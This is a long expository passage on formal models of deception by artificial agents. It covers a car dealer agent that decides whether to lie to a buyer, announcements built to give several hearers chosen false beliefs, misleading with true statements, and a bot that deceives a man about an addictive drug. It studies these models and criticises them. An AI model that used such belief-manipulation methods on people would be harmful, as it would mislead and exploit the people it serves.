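believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P).

The sign :- means "if". The dealer may infer that an agent believes C if the dealer thinks the agent believes P and infers C from P. A companion rule works backwards from C, so a dealer that wants the buyer to believe C can find which belief P the buyer still lacks.

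Simulate ToM would accept some useless answers if the preconditions did not hold. If the buyer already believed c, c would follow no matter what the dealer said, so every answer would pass. If the buyer already believed ¬p, adding p would make the model contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including c.

### Estimating the chance of success

To estimate its chance of success, θ, the dealer uses three numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer's trust in the dealer's answer is α. The dealer's communicative skill, β, is how well it can read that trust. Its confidence in its model of the buyer is γ, which here applies to the whole model and not to a single entry. The estimate is their product:

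θ = α × β × γ

The dealer's ratings for trust, skill and confidence are multiplied to give θ. A reckless dealer attempts deception if θ is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if θ is at least 0.75. If the three ratings are equal, each must be at least about 0.63 for the reckless dealer to try and about 0.91 for the cautious one. A cautious dealer that rates all three at 0.9 therefore tells the truth, because θ is 0.729.

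The three numbers don't depend on which answer the dealer is considering, so θ is the same for every answer. If several answers would lead the buyer to c, Pars Pro Toto cannot rank them and, as written, keeps the last one it tested.

Sarkadi and colleagues chose the thresholds without deriving them, but simple decision theory can help interpret them. Suppose the dealer gains G from a successful deception, loses L from a failed one, and gains nothing from honesty. An attempt is then worthwhile on average if θ is at least L / (G + L). A threshold of 0.75 suits a dealer that would lose three times as much from failure as it would gain from success, and 0.25 suits one that would lose a third as much. The model itself contains no payoffs, and a dealer faces no consequences if its lie fails.

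Because the numbers are multiplied and neither β nor γ can exceed 1, θ can never be higher than α. A dealer that is bad at reading trust therefore always underestimates its chances. The formula cannot represent overconfidence, which is surely a common reason that lies fail.

### How the buyer interprets the answer

The buyer follows a third algorithm, Totum Ex Parte. It asks the dealer about p because it believes that the dealer knows. The buyer at first believes the answer, then compares its trust, α, with its own threshold, which is 0.25 for a "credulous" buyer and 0.75 for a "sceptical" one. If α reaches the threshold, the buyer keeps the belief; otherwise, it replaces the belief with its opposite. Finally, a buyer that now believes p concludes c if c follows from its beliefs but would not follow without p.

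Either way, the buyer has satisfied its desire, which was only to have a belief about the car's safety, true or false.

Believing first and checking afterwards resembles Truth-Default Theory, another psychological account that Sarkadi reviews. In that theory, people accept what others say until something in the context makes them suspicious. The buyer in the 2019 model cannot become suspicious during the exchange because the programmer fixes α beforehand.

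The buyer does not simulate the dealer, so it does not consider what the dealer wants it to believe or why the dealer might have given that answer. Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) compares three of his group's models and records no deception detection for this one, because he distinguishes the ability to detect deception from a tendency to believe or disbelieve. Other models give the hearer a deeper picture of the speaker. In the recursive kind that Alon, Barnby and colleagues describe, each agent also models how the other models it.

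### A lie that works and a truth that misleads

In Sarkadi and colleagues' car sale example, trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8, so θ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Because the dealer is reckless, it says that the car is safe. The buyer is sceptical, but its trust of 0.8 is above its threshold of 0.75, so it believes the answer and concludes that it should buy. A cautious dealer with the same numbers would have said that the car was not safe, and the buyer would have believed that too.

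In the example of unintended deception, the dealer is cautious and trust is only 0.4, while skill and confidence are both still 0.8, so the estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. The dealer first chooses "safe" as the answer that would produce c, but says "not safe" instead because 0.256 is below the threshold of 0.75. The sceptical buyer takes this for a lie, comes to believe that the car is safe, and infers that it should buy. The dealer wanted this conclusion but had considered it too risky to pursue.

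A reckless dealer facing the same buyer does worse by lying. Its estimate of 0.256 is just above its threshold of 0.25, so it says "safe". The buyer disbelieves this as well, concludes that the car is unsafe and has no reason to buy it. The table compares both dealers against the sceptical buyer:

| | Trust 0.8, estimate 0.512 | Trust 0.4, estimate 0.256 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless dealer | Says "safe"; the buyer believes it and concludes that it should buy | Says "safe"; the buyer believes the car is unsafe |
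| Cautious dealer | Says "not safe"; the buyer believes it | Says "not safe"; the buyer believes the car is safe and concludes that it should buy |

The reckless dealer fails only narrowly at low trust. If its skill were 0.78 instead of 0.8, its estimate would fall to 0.2496 and it would tell the truth, so the buyer would conclude that it should buy. A credulous buyer with the same trust of 0.4 would instead believe both the reckless dealer's lie and the cautious dealer's honest answer.

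Sarkadi and colleagues evaluate the model on all four pairings of dealer and buyer, with trust and estimated success each either above or below the relevant threshold. Three of the sixteen combinations are impossible because θ cannot exceed α. In eight of the other thirteen, the buyer concludes that it should buy, in four because it believes a lie and in four because it disbelieves an honest answer. The only lie that fails is the reckless dealer's lie to the sceptical buyer. This too follows from the formula, because a dealer lies only if θ, and therefore α, is at least as high as the dealer's threshold, so the buyer can disbelieve the lie only if its own threshold is higher than the dealer's.

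Sarkadi and colleagues conclude from cases of unintended deception that sceptical attitudes can harm the agents that hold them. They argue that a sceptical buyer can give a dealer who wants to deceive it a "free-reward", because the dealer gets what it wants without having to deceive. But two of the four combinations in which an honest answer misleads involve a credulous buyer whose trust is below 0.25. Scepticism only widens the range of trust over which a buyer believes the opposite of what it hears.

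The paper's definition of deception requires intention, so it is also doubtful whether the honest dealer has deceived anyone. The cautious dealer planned to give the buyer this belief but dropped the plan, and it gave an answer that it had rejected as ineffective in its simulation.

Sarkadi and colleagues say that their agents would need a higher order of theory of mind to deliberately mislead the buyer with the truth. Yet the dealer already has access to the buyer's level of trust. It uses it only to decide whether to attempt deception. When the dealer simulates the buyer, it applies the Trust Rule, which always assumes that the buyer believes the answer. If the dealer simulated the buyer's actual procedure, with trust at 0.4 and a threshold of 0.75, it would find that "not safe" leads to c and "safe" does not.

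### The exchange as interpreter rules

Sarkadi and colleagues build the model into AgentSpeak by adding two rules for receiving a question and two for receiving an answer. The function Conf() returns "true" if the dealer's profile and its estimate of success favour an attempt to deceive. Trust() returns "true" if the buyer's profile and its trust favour believing the answer, x.

| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
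|---|---|---|
| ASK1 | The dealer receives the question whether p; in its model, the buyer believes p → c, believes neither p nor ¬p, and would believe c if it believed p; Conf() is true | The dealer replies p |
| ASK2 | As for ASK1, but Conf() is false | The dealer replies p if it believes p, ¬p if it believes ¬p, and otherwise that it does not know |
| RESPONSE1 | The buyer receives the answer x; Trust() is true | The buyer adds x[i] to its belief base |
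| RESPONSE2 | The buyer receives the answer x; Trust() is false | The buyer adds ¬x[i] to its belief base |

ASK1 requires the dealer to believe that the buyer has no view on p, not just to lack information about the buyer's view. The dealer can infer this from the buyer's question using a rule suggested by Sarkadi and colleagues, which says that an agent that desires to believe something does not believe it yet. When the buyer asks whether the car is safe, the dealer can conclude that the buyer does not know and that a false answer will not contradict an existing belief.

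The honest reply in ASK2 is more informative than AgentSpeak's automatic untell because a dealer that believes the car is unsafe says so, and one that has never looked at it says it does not know.

ASK1 is narrower than Pars Pro Toto because it can only deceive by saying yes. If the buyer asks whether car1 is unsafe, the useful lie is "no". Pars Pro Toto would find that answer, since it tries every available action. ASK1 doesn't apply here because it tests only whether answering yes would lead to c, and confirming that the car is unsafe would not.

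ASK1 is also too broad to be a rule for deception, because it has no premise that the dealer disbelieves p or c. Sarkadi and colleagues say that the dealer gives this reply whether or not it believes the answer. If the dealer believes both p and c, its "yes" is sincere advice. If it believes that the car is safe but badly overpriced, and expects the buyer to buy any safe car, "yes" is a half-truth. The answer is bullshit if the dealer has never looked at the car, and a lie if the dealer believes the car is unsafe. ASK1 produces the same message in all these cases, whereas Panisson and colleagues had made lying, bullshit and deception separate options for their 2018 dealer. An observer would have to add the condition B_i(¬c) from Sarkadi and colleagues' definition to pick out deception, and B_i(¬p) to pick out lies.

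The rules and the algorithms also differ on what a dealer does once it has decided not to deceive. Under ASK2 it tells the truth, while under Pars Pro Toto it picks at random from the answers that would not lead the buyer to c. In the car sale both procedures yield "not safe". But if the dealer believes car1 *is* safe and expects the buyer to distrust it, the truthful answer, "safe", would lead to c, so Pars Pro Toto leaves only "not safe". The dealer would then tell a lie that, by its own simulation, works against the sale. ASK2 avoids this and is closer to what Sarkadi and colleagues seem to have intended.

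Under RESPONSE2, if the dealer says that the car is safe and the buyer distrusts the dealer, the buyer stores ¬safe(car1)[source(dealer)], which names the dealer as the source of a claim it never made. Another Jason rule in the model lets an agent infer that the source of a belief holds that belief, so the buyer will also infer that the dealer thinks the car is unsafe, which is a reasonable guess about a liar. But someone reading the belief base later could not tell whether the dealer said the car was unsafe and the buyer trusted it, or the dealer said the car was safe and the buyer did not.

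### Distrust and disbelief

The most questionable part of the model is that a buyer that doesn't trust an answer believes its opposite. Suppose the buyer's trust, α, is the probability that the dealer's answer is true, and the buyer has no other evidence about the car. If α is 0.4 and the dealer says "not safe", the probability that the car is safe is 0.6. A sceptical buyer doesn't believe the dealer's answer at any probability below 0.75, yet it believes the opposite at 0.6. Its behaviour is stranger still when α is 0.7, because it believes the opposite even though that has a probability of only 0.3.

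A buyer that consistently applied its standard of 0.75 would believe the answer at a trust of 0.75 or more, believe the opposite at 0.25 or less, and suspend judgement in between. At a trust of 0.4, it would have no belief about the car's safety, whichever answer it heard. The cautious dealer's honest answer would no longer lead it to buy. The reckless dealer's lie would still fail, but the buyer would remain undecided instead of correctly believing that the car is unsafe. The credulous buyer's behaviour is easier to defend, because it believes the opposite of an answer only when its trust is below 0.25, which gives the opposite a probability above 0.75.

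*Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) gives a formal way for a hearer to suspend judgement. An agent that does not trust a source on some subject essentially ignores what the source reports about it. For example, a patient believes a doctor's report that he is ill but disregards the doctor's opinion about jewellery. The method weakens a report before the hearer takes it in. If the hearer does not trust the speaker to tell two situations apart, it treats a report of either one as equally good evidence for the other. A buyer who did not trust the dealer to tell safe from unsafe would weaken "not safe" to "either safe or not safe" and learn nothing.

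However, this kind of trust concerns the speaker's competence, while the buyer doubts the dealer's honesty. Believing the opposite of what a speaker says makes sense when the speaker is knowledgeable and nearly always lies, because its answers are then as informative as an honest speaker's. A buyer would need evidence that the dealer lies this often, and a trust of 0.4 is far too high to indicate that.

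### Fixed numbers and enumerated cases

Sarkadi and colleagues do not model where α, β and γ come from. They say this would change the focus of their paper, and refer readers to other work on computing trust. These values stay fixed within an exchange. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) instead describes hearers that revise their trust along with their beliefs. For example, someone who hears that the Earth is flat may find the claim slightly more likely than before, but will also consider the speaker less reliable. Similarly, a buyer that already had a mechanic's report on car1 could lower its trust in a dealer that contradicted the report. The buyer in Sarkadi and colleagues' model has no earlier belief about the car to compare with the dealer's answer, and its trust stays the same however many times the dealer lies.

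This limits what the model can show about reckless and cautious dealers. Caution is supposed to protect a dealer from the harm of being caught lying, but that harm would normally come later, as lost trust or lost sales. In a single exchange with fixed trust, a reckless dealer loses nothing if the buyer catches it lying.

Unlike the 2018 model of Panisson and colleagues, the 2019 model of Sarkadi and colleagues represents uncertainty. If α, β and γ are all 1, then θ is 1, both kinds of dealer attempt the deception, and both kinds of buyer believe the answer. Sarkadi and colleagues likewise say that their dealer would always succeed with absolute knowledge. Lies can fail and honest answers can mislead only when these numbers fall below 1. In his chapter for Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi credits the 2019 model, but not the 2018 one, with representing uncertainty and unintended deception,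 and describes both models as explainable and implemented. A third model, of deceptive storytelling in dialogue, has deception detection but no implementation.

The buyer concludes that it should buy in eight of the possible combinations, but Sarkadi and colleagues do not indicate how often each would occur. The count depends on the thresholds, the multiplication and the rule about disbelief. The Jason implementation shows that a program can carry out the reasoning, but not that people or other programs reason this way. Clark's "lying machine" of 2010, which Sarkadi and colleagues discuss as one of the closest earlier works, builds misleading arguments out of fallacies that people commonly commit, and Clark did evaluate it in psychological studies. Sarkadi and colleagues regard the ability to analyse deceptive machines without user studies as an advantage of their approach. This ability helps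 in finding out what the rules imply, but the model cannot show whether real hearers who distrust an answer go on to believe its opposite.

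## Choosing one announcement to steer several agents' beliefs and choices

A dealer that answers one buyer's question has to predict only one reaction. If it posts a notice about car1 for several buyers to read, it has to predict what each of them will make of the same words, and it may want them to reach different conclusions. Hunter, Schwarzentruber and Tsang (2017), in *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements*, study this as the propositional announcement problem. Each hearer i starts with beliefs K_i, and the speaker has a target ψ_i that it wants hearer i to believe. The speaker looks for a single announcement φ such that

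K_i ∗ φ ⊨ ψ_i for every hearer i

Here K_i ∗ φ is what hearer i believes after revising its beliefs to include φ. The announcement may be true or false, but it cannot contradict itself. "Propositional" means that the beliefs, targets and announcement are all about plain facts, such as whether the car is safe, and not about what anyone believes.

A speaker that could message each hearer privately would not need one announcement that works for all of them, because it could tell each hearer whatever it wanted that hearer to believe. Hunter and colleagues consider a controller that can only broadcast to its robots and wants to send as few messages as possible. A deceiver has another reason to prefer a single announcement, because hearers who compare what they heard will find that it told them all the same thing.

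The problem is also easy if all the targets could be true together, since the speaker can announce all of them. But if the targets contradict one another, at least one must be false, so a speaker that succeeds always leaves at least one hearer with a false belief, even if the announcement is true.

### How a hearer gives up a belief

Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 model had no procedure for giving up a belief, but belief revision theory supplies one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It treats an agent's beliefs as a logically closed set, meaning the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

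The encyclopedia's page on the *AGM Postulates* lists eight conditions that a revision must satisfy. One is that the hearer always believes the announcement afterwards. Two others require that if the announcement is consistent with the hearer's existing beliefs, the hearer just adds it and draws the consequences. The general idea is to change beliefs as little as possible because, according to *Dynamics of Beliefs*, information usually takes effort to obtain, so an agent shouldn't discard it without a serious reason.

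The postulates do not determine which beliefs a hearer should give up when an announcement contradicts them. Hunter and colleagues mostly use a method from Dalal (1988), *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*. A situation is a complete list of which facts are true and which are false. The Hamming distance between two situations is the number of facts on which they differ. After accepting φ, a hearer considers possible only the situations that make φ true and are closest to one it previously thought possible. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) define a family of such procedures, one for each way of measuring distance.

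Suppose a buyer believes that car1 is safe (p) and that it passed its inspection last spring (r). The dealer's notice says that the car is not safe. There are four situations to consider:

| Situation | Does it fit the notice? | Distance from the buyer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed | No | 0 |
| Safe, failed | No | 1 |
| Unsafe, passed | Yes | 1 |
| Unsafe, failed | Yes | 2 |

"Unsafe, passed" is the closer of the two situations that fit the notice, so the buyer now believes ¬p ∧ r. It no longer believes the car is safe, but still believes it passed the inspection. It has also given up r → p, the rule that the car is safe if it passed, which it held because p implies it. Dalal's operator counts the facts that change and ignores any connection between them. A buyer that had relied on the rule might have doubted the inspection instead.

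### One statement, opposite conclusions

Eiter, Hunter and Schwarzentruber (2021), in *How Hard to Tell?*, give the example of two robots that herd sheep. One sheep has left the flock, and the controller wants R1 to retrieve it while R2 corners the others. The robots have different rules:

R1 believes: ¬corner ∨ retrieve

R2 believes: ¬corner ∨ ¬retrieve

R1 believes that if the sheep need cornering, there is a stray to retrieve, and R2 believes that if they need cornering, there is no stray. The controller's targets are "retrieve" for R1 and "corner ∧ ¬retrieve" for R2. It broadcasts "corner", which contradicts neither robot's beliefs, so each robot adds it to them and applies its own rule. R1 concludes that it must retrieve a sheep, and R2 concludes that there is none to retrieve.

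Eiter and colleagues assume that both robots use Dalal's operator, but any AGM procedure would give the same result here, because the postulates determine the result when an announcement is consistent with the hearer's beliefs. Apart from rewordings, "corner" is the only announcement that works. It leaves R2 with a false belief, since a sheep really has strayed. If the flock does need cornering, the controller has misled R2 with a true statement, as a dealer does with a half-truth.

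In Hunter and colleagues' earlier version, a controller wants one of two surveillance robots to check the gate while the other keeps patrolling. It can achieve this by broadcasting "patrol".

Eiter and colleagues apply the same pattern to a trial. The prosecutor believes that if there is a proper account of the evidence, the accused is guilty, while the accused believes that if there is one, he is not guilty. When the judge announces that there is a proper account, the prosecutor concludes that the accused is guilty, and the accused concludes that he is not.

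One of them must be wrong, whatever the truth is. If the judge thinks the accused is guilty and intends him to conclude the opposite, this is deception. A judge with no view on his guilt knows that the announcement will mislead someone, but not whom. Most definitions in the first section would not count that as deception, because they require the speaker to disbelieve the particular claim the hearer comes to believe.

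### Swapping two buyers' opinions

Some combinations of beliefs cannot be brought about by any single announcement. Hunter and colleagues prove this with two hearers and a single fact, p. Suppose p means that car1 is safe. A hopeful buyer believes p, a gloomy buyer believes ¬p, and the dealer wants them to swap opinions. The dealer can announce p, announce ¬p, or say something empty such as "it is either safe or not". Announcing p leaves the hopeful buyer's opinion unchanged, announcing ¬p leaves the gloomy buyer's unchanged, and the empty statement changes neither.

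The swap becomes possible if the dealer has more to talk about. Suppose the hopeful buyer believes that the car is safe, passed its inspection and has had one owner. The gloomy buyer believes that it is unsafe, failed its inspection and has had several owners. Both use Dalal's operator. The dealer announces:

"Either car1 is unsafe but passed its inspection and has had one owner, or it is safe but failed its inspection and has had several owners."

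| Situation in the announcement | Distance from the hopeful buyer's beliefs | Distance from the gloomy buyer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, passed, one owner | 1 | 2 |
| Safe, failed, several owners | 2 | 1 |

The announcement contradicts each buyer's beliefs, so each moves to the closer of the two situations. The hopeful buyer now believes the car is unsafe, and the gloomy buyer now believes it is safe. Each changes its belief about safety to avoid changing two other beliefs.

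Eiter and colleagues prove that this construction is general. For hearers that follow the AGM postulates, a solution exists exactly when the speaker can pick, for each hearer, a situation in which that hearer's target holds and which is closer to that hearer's beliefs than any picked situation that violates the target. The speaker then announces that one of the picked situations is the real one, so the announcement never needs more alternatives than there are hearers.

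They also show that if there is any solution, there is a vaguest one, φ\*, which every other solution implies. If φ\* is false, every other solution is false too, so a speaker that would rather not lie has to check only φ\*. A speaker that believes φ\* can announce φ\* sincerely and still reach all its targets.

In the swap, the dealer's announcement is φ\* and is the only solution. The dealer in earlier sections believed that car1 was unsafe but had passed its inspection. If the dealer also believes that the car has had one owner, it can make the announcement sincerely, giving the hopeful buyer a belief that the dealer shares while deceiving the gloomy buyer. If the dealer believes that the car has had several owners, no sincere announcement will produce the swap.

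Someone who suspected the dealer might want to work out what an agent was told from its beliefs before and after. Eiter and colleagues discuss related work on this problem by Nicolas Schwind and colleagues, who look for an announcement that produces an exact set of beliefs. A manipulator only needs each hearer's new beliefs to include the target.

### How hard the search is

With m facts there are 2^m situations, so a speaker that tries every one soon has too many to test. Complexity theorists ask whether a cleverer method could avoid this in the worst case. For Dalal's operator, Hunter and colleagues showed that the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, and Eiter and colleagues proved that it is as hard as any problem in that class, which makes it Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A computer could solve the problems in this class by guessing an answer and then checking it, where each check may itself require a hard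 search. Here the guess is one situation per hearer. The checks are hard because a short formula can stand for a vast number of situations, and the speaker has to find how far away the nearest one is.

If each hearer's beliefs are in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", the speaker can compute the distances quickly. The guess is then the only hard part, and the problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling and routing problems that computers routinely solve at moderate sizes.

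Matthew Ginsberg's operator makes choosing an announcement much harder. A hearer that uses it finds every largest subset of its beliefs that is consistent with the announcement. It then accepts only what follows from the announcement no matter which of those subsets it keeps. The operator does not count changes, so two situations can be impossible to rank. In the swap, the gloomy buyer could keep either its beliefs about the inspection and the owners or its belief that the car is unsafe. Neither set contains the other, so the buyer ends up with no opinion on safety. The hopeful buyer also ends up with no opinion, so the dealer's announcement fails with both.

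| Revision method | Complexity of finding out whether an announcement exists |
|---|---|
| Dalal, beliefs listed as alternatives | NP-complete |
| Dalal, beliefs in any form | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ginsberg, two hearers | PSPACE-complete |
| Ginsberg, any number of hearers | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-completeness means that every method takes exponential time on some instances. Computer scientists believe the same is true for the other three rows but haven't proved it. With Ginsberg's operator, the announcement can also be enormous. To stop one hearer settling on an unwanted situation, the speaker may have to add a more attractive one, which may steer another hearer the wrong way and require yet another addition.

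These results give hearers little protection because they describe the worst case, and a dealer needs to solve only its own case. With six relevant facts and two buyers, it has 64 situations and 4,096 pairs to try, which a computer can do almost instantly. With twenty facts there are about a trillion pairs, so trying them all becomes impractical, but the dealer can choose to talk about fewer facts. Anyone can find the herding and trial announcements by hand.

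Hunter and colleagues stress how much easier their problem is than the corresponding one for agents with nested beliefs, which the next section covers. In the logic of arbitrary public announcements, no program can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, and even a much simplified version is NEXPTIME-complete. The comparison is inexact because those results concern whether a formula could hold in some model, whereas the propositional problem starts from particular agents with given beliefs. Eiter and colleagues cite a lower complexity, PSPACE, for checking a formula of that logic against a model that lists every situation explicitly.

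### AnnB, an announcement finder for simulated robots

To show that the idea is usable, Hunter and colleagues wrote AnnB, a program that controls simulated robots by changing what they believe. A table pairs beliefs with behaviours such as wandering or patrolling, and each robot performs the first behaviour in the table whose paired belief it holds. By convention, each robot also starts with a belief about its own colour that the others lack, so robots can react differently to the same message.

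The user enters each robot's beliefs and a ranking of how plausible the robot finds each situation, which is enough to specify any AGM procedure. AnnB then tries combinations of one situation per robot until it finds an announcement or runs out. In the demonstration, the user wants a yellow robot to stop patrolling and guard the north entrance while a red one keeps patrolling, so the user specifies that the yellow robot should stop believing "patrol" and the red one should keep believing it. One button finds an announcement and another applies it, and the robots then change their behaviour on the screen.

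Hunter and colleagues prove that any announcement the program returns will produce the target beliefs if the user has described the robots correctly. They did not measure the program's speed systematically, but say that running times quickly become unmanageable for large instances. After each announcement, the user also has to enter new plausibility rankings by hand before searching for another. The demonstration therefore supports only the claim that a controller can direct a few simple robots by broadcasting statements instead of orders. The robots have no interests of their own, so giving them the right beliefs is enough to control their behaviour.

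### Announcements that change what players do

An agent with its own goals is harder to steer, because its actions depend on what it wants and on what others are likely to do. In *Stabilizing Boolean Games by Sharing Information*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues study this with Boolean games, in which each player controls some yes-or-no choices and has a goal written as a logical formula. They add facts that no player controls and that players may be wrong about. An outsider called the principal knows these facts and can truthfully announce some of them to everyone or to particular players.

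In their main example, Bob likes Alice and wrongly believes that she likes him. Alice wants to be at the pub only if Bob isn't there. More exactly, her goal is for just one of them to be at the pub. Bob's goal is that Alice likes him and that they are in the same place, either both at the pub or both at home. Going to the pub costs 10 and staying at home costs nothing. A player's score is

1 + μ − cost, if it believes its goal is met

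−cost, otherwise

where μ is the most the player could spend, here 10. The formula ensures that a player always prefers meeting its goal to saving money.

| Who goes to the pub | Alice's score | Bob's score, if he believes Alice likes him | Bob's score after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Only Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bob | 11 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −10 | 1 | −10 |

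While Bob believes that Alice likes him, no outcome is stable. If both stay at home, Alice would rather go out. If she goes, Bob would rather follow her. If both are at the pub, she would rather leave, and then he would too. The principal tells Bob that Alice does not like him. He can no longer meet his goal in either place, so he stays at home to save money, and Alice goes to the pub alone. Neither would now do better by changing plans.

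The announcement removes Bob's desire to go to the pub, which he had only as a means to his ultimate goal, but it doesn't change that goal. Guiraud, Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Speech acts as announcements*, also separate beliefs from goals in their logic. An announcement removes situations from those that the hearer believes possible but doesn't change a second copy, which represents the hearer's goals. They prove that no announcement changes a hearer's goals. Even a request produces a new goal only if the hearer is cooperative, meaning that it adopts a goal once it believes that the speaker wants it to.

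A truthful principal still has a lot of power, partly because it can choose what to leave out. In a variant of the example, Bob's goal requires either of two facts, r or s. He believes r, which is false, and disbelieves s, which is true. If the principal tells him that r is false, he gives up and the game becomes stable. If it then tells him that s is true, he regains hope and the game becomes unstable. A principal that wants stability therefore has a reason to withhold the second fact. Grant and colleagues also consider principals that want a particular outcome, which mathematically need not be one the players would choose.

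The conference paper *Manipulating Boolean Games Through Communication* lets the principal announce only the values of individual facts, so the principal can hide things but not mislead. The journal version also allows statements containing "or", which can mislead.

Three players sit in a circle. Each can meet its goal by acting, at a cost of 1, but its goal is also met if the next player acts or if a certain outside condition holds. None of the three outside conditions holds, so each player wants to act only if the next one does not, and with three players no combination of choices suits everyone. Player 1 also wrongly believes an unrelated claim, q₄. The principal tells player 1 "q₁ or not q₄", where q₁ is the outside condition that would meet player 1's goal. The statement is true because q₄ is false, but player 1, who believes q₄, infers q₁ and stops acting. Player 3 then has to act,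 player 2 does not, and the game is stable.

Neither player 1 nor player 2 has acted and q₁ is false, so player 1 has missed its goal while believing that it has met it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the principal is "essentially misleading an agent".

The order of two true statements can also matter. Suppose car1 is unsafe and has had several owners. A buyer has no view on whether it is safe, but wrongly believes that it has had one owner. The dealer says, "Either it has had several owners or it is safe," and the buyer concludes that it is safe. The dealer then says that the car has had several owners. The buyer gives up its belief that there was one owner but keeps the conclusion that depended on it, because the new statement does not contradict that conclusion. If the dealer had made the statements in the opposite order, the buyer would still have no view on whether the car is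 safe. Grant and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that order matters, and Dalal's operator gives the same result. A buyer that recorded its reasons for each belief could avoid the mistake.

### If the principal could lie

Grant and colleagues leave a lying principal for future work, but in their model, lying would give the principal more announcements to choose from. With four facts, a truthful principal that announces individual facts to everyone has 15 options, because it can only choose which facts to reveal. A lying principal has 80, because it can call each fact true, call it false, or leave it out. In the three-player game, it could simply tell player 1 that q₁ is true.

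A lying principal can also influence players whose beliefs are already correct. Suppose that Alice does like Bob but wants to avoid him, perhaps because she owes him money. A truthful principal can tell Bob nothing new, so the game stays unstable, but a lying principal can stabilize it by telling Bob that Alice dislikes him, which keeps him at home until he discovers the lie.

Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether any announcement of individual facts stabilises a game is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof still works if the announcement may be false, so allowing false announcements makes the search no easier or harder in the worst case.

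The players would have to update their beliefs differently, though. In one version of the model, a player keeps a set of situations it considers possible and crosses out those that contradict the announcement. The real situation is always in the set, so a truthful announcement always leaves at least one situation. A lie could contradict every situation in the set, leaving the player with no view of the world, and it would need a revision procedure such as Dalal's to recover. The player would also lose its reason for accepting every announcement, which was that the principal always told the truth.

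### From persuasion to influence

Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, connect beliefs and choices in a single logic that does not require the speaker to be truthful. In their terms, i persuades j of φ if i knowingly brings it about that j believes φ, when this was not going to happen anyway. Deception adds one condition:

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i(X¬φ)

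The X means "at the next moment", so the persuader believes that φ will be false when the hearer comes to believe it. Agent i influences agent j's conduct if i knowingly brings it about that j, by choosing rationally, will make something happen.

Which choice is rational depends on the hearer. Each possible future is good, neutral or bad for an agent. An optimistic agent compares actions by the best result it thinks each could have, and a pessimistic agent by the worst. Bonnet and colleagues prove that an agent *i* can influence an optimistic agent *j* to do an action *a* by persuading *j* that *a* may turn out well and that no other action will. Agent *i* must also know that *j* will be able to do *a* and will choose as an optimist. If *j* is a pessimist, it is enough to persuade *j* that *a* has no bad consequences and that every alternative has some. A car dealer would therefore describe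 the pleasures of owning car1 to an optimist. To a pessimist, the dealer would also describe the dangers of being without a car.

Bonnet and colleagues give the example of an online bot that tells John, who has back pain, that a drug will remove his pain without causing dependency. The bot knows the drug is addictive. John believes the bot and takes the drug, but stops when his wife Ann later hides the pills. The bot influences John by changing his beliefs, while Ann influences him by removing an option, which the researchers call regimentation.

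They also classify deception by how the deceiver expects it to affect the hearer. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver believes the false belief will be bad for the hearer, benevolent if it believes the false belief will be good for the hearer, and reckless if it does not know. The bot's deception is malevolent. This classification is independent of the distinction between lies and half-truths. Deception is defined by the belief the persuader produces, not by its words, so a controller that knowingly leads R2 to believe that no sheep has strayed deceives R2 even if it does so by truthfully broadcasting "corner".

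The logic explains less about how persuasion works. In the example, Bonnet and colleagues assume from the start that the bot knows its suggestion will change John's mind. The announcement problem could supply that step. A dealer could set "buying car1 is my only good option" as the target for each buyer and search for a statement that produces it. Neither model allows the speaker to be unsure whether the hearer will respond as planned, whereas Sarkadi and colleagues' dealer could be.

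### What the speaker has to know

The announcement problem assumes that the speaker knows exactly what each hearer believes, and small errors can ruin a plan. In the swap, suppose the gloomy buyer actually believed that car1 had had one owner, but the dealer's model of its beliefs was otherwise correct. The buyer's beliefs would then be one step from "unsafe, passed, one owner" and two from "safe, failed, several owners", so it would still believe that the car is unsafe. In the herding example, a controller that was wrong about R2's rule could send both robots after the same sheep.

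The speaker also has to know how each hearer revises its beliefs. AnnB's user can enter this information because the user designs the robots. It is hard to see how a dealer could learn it about a buyer, yet the dealer needs it, because the announcement to the two buyers works with Dalal's operator but fails with Ginsberg's. Announcements consistent with what the hearers already believe, such as those in the herding and trial examples, are safer because every AGM procedure treats them alike.

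The AGM hearers also believe whatever they are told, unless it contradicts itself. They don't consider the dealer's reasons for publishing such an odd sentence about inspections and owners. Similarly, the prosecutor in the trial doesn't consider what the accused will conclude from the judge's statement, although both hear it.

Researchers are still working out how to extend belief revision to agents that do consider such things. According to *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026), most existing approaches restrict which announcements they allow, for example to public ones, and researchers understand little about how the methods relate to each other. *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (2024) offers a way to construct an update that gives one agent false beliefs about what the others believe, without changing the others' beliefs.

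## Lies to hearers who reason about each other's beliefs

Logicians use models of possible worlds to represent hearers who reason about what other hearers believe. For each world, the model lists the worlds each agent would consider possible if that world were the real one. Logicians draw an agent's list as arrows from that world to the worlds on the list, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds its arrows lead to from that world.

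Take the dealer, the buyer and two worlds. Car1 is unsafe in one world, which is the real one, and safe in the other. The dealer has inspected the car and the buyer hasn't:

| World | The dealer considers possible | The buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (real) | Unsafe | Unsafe, safe |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe, safe |

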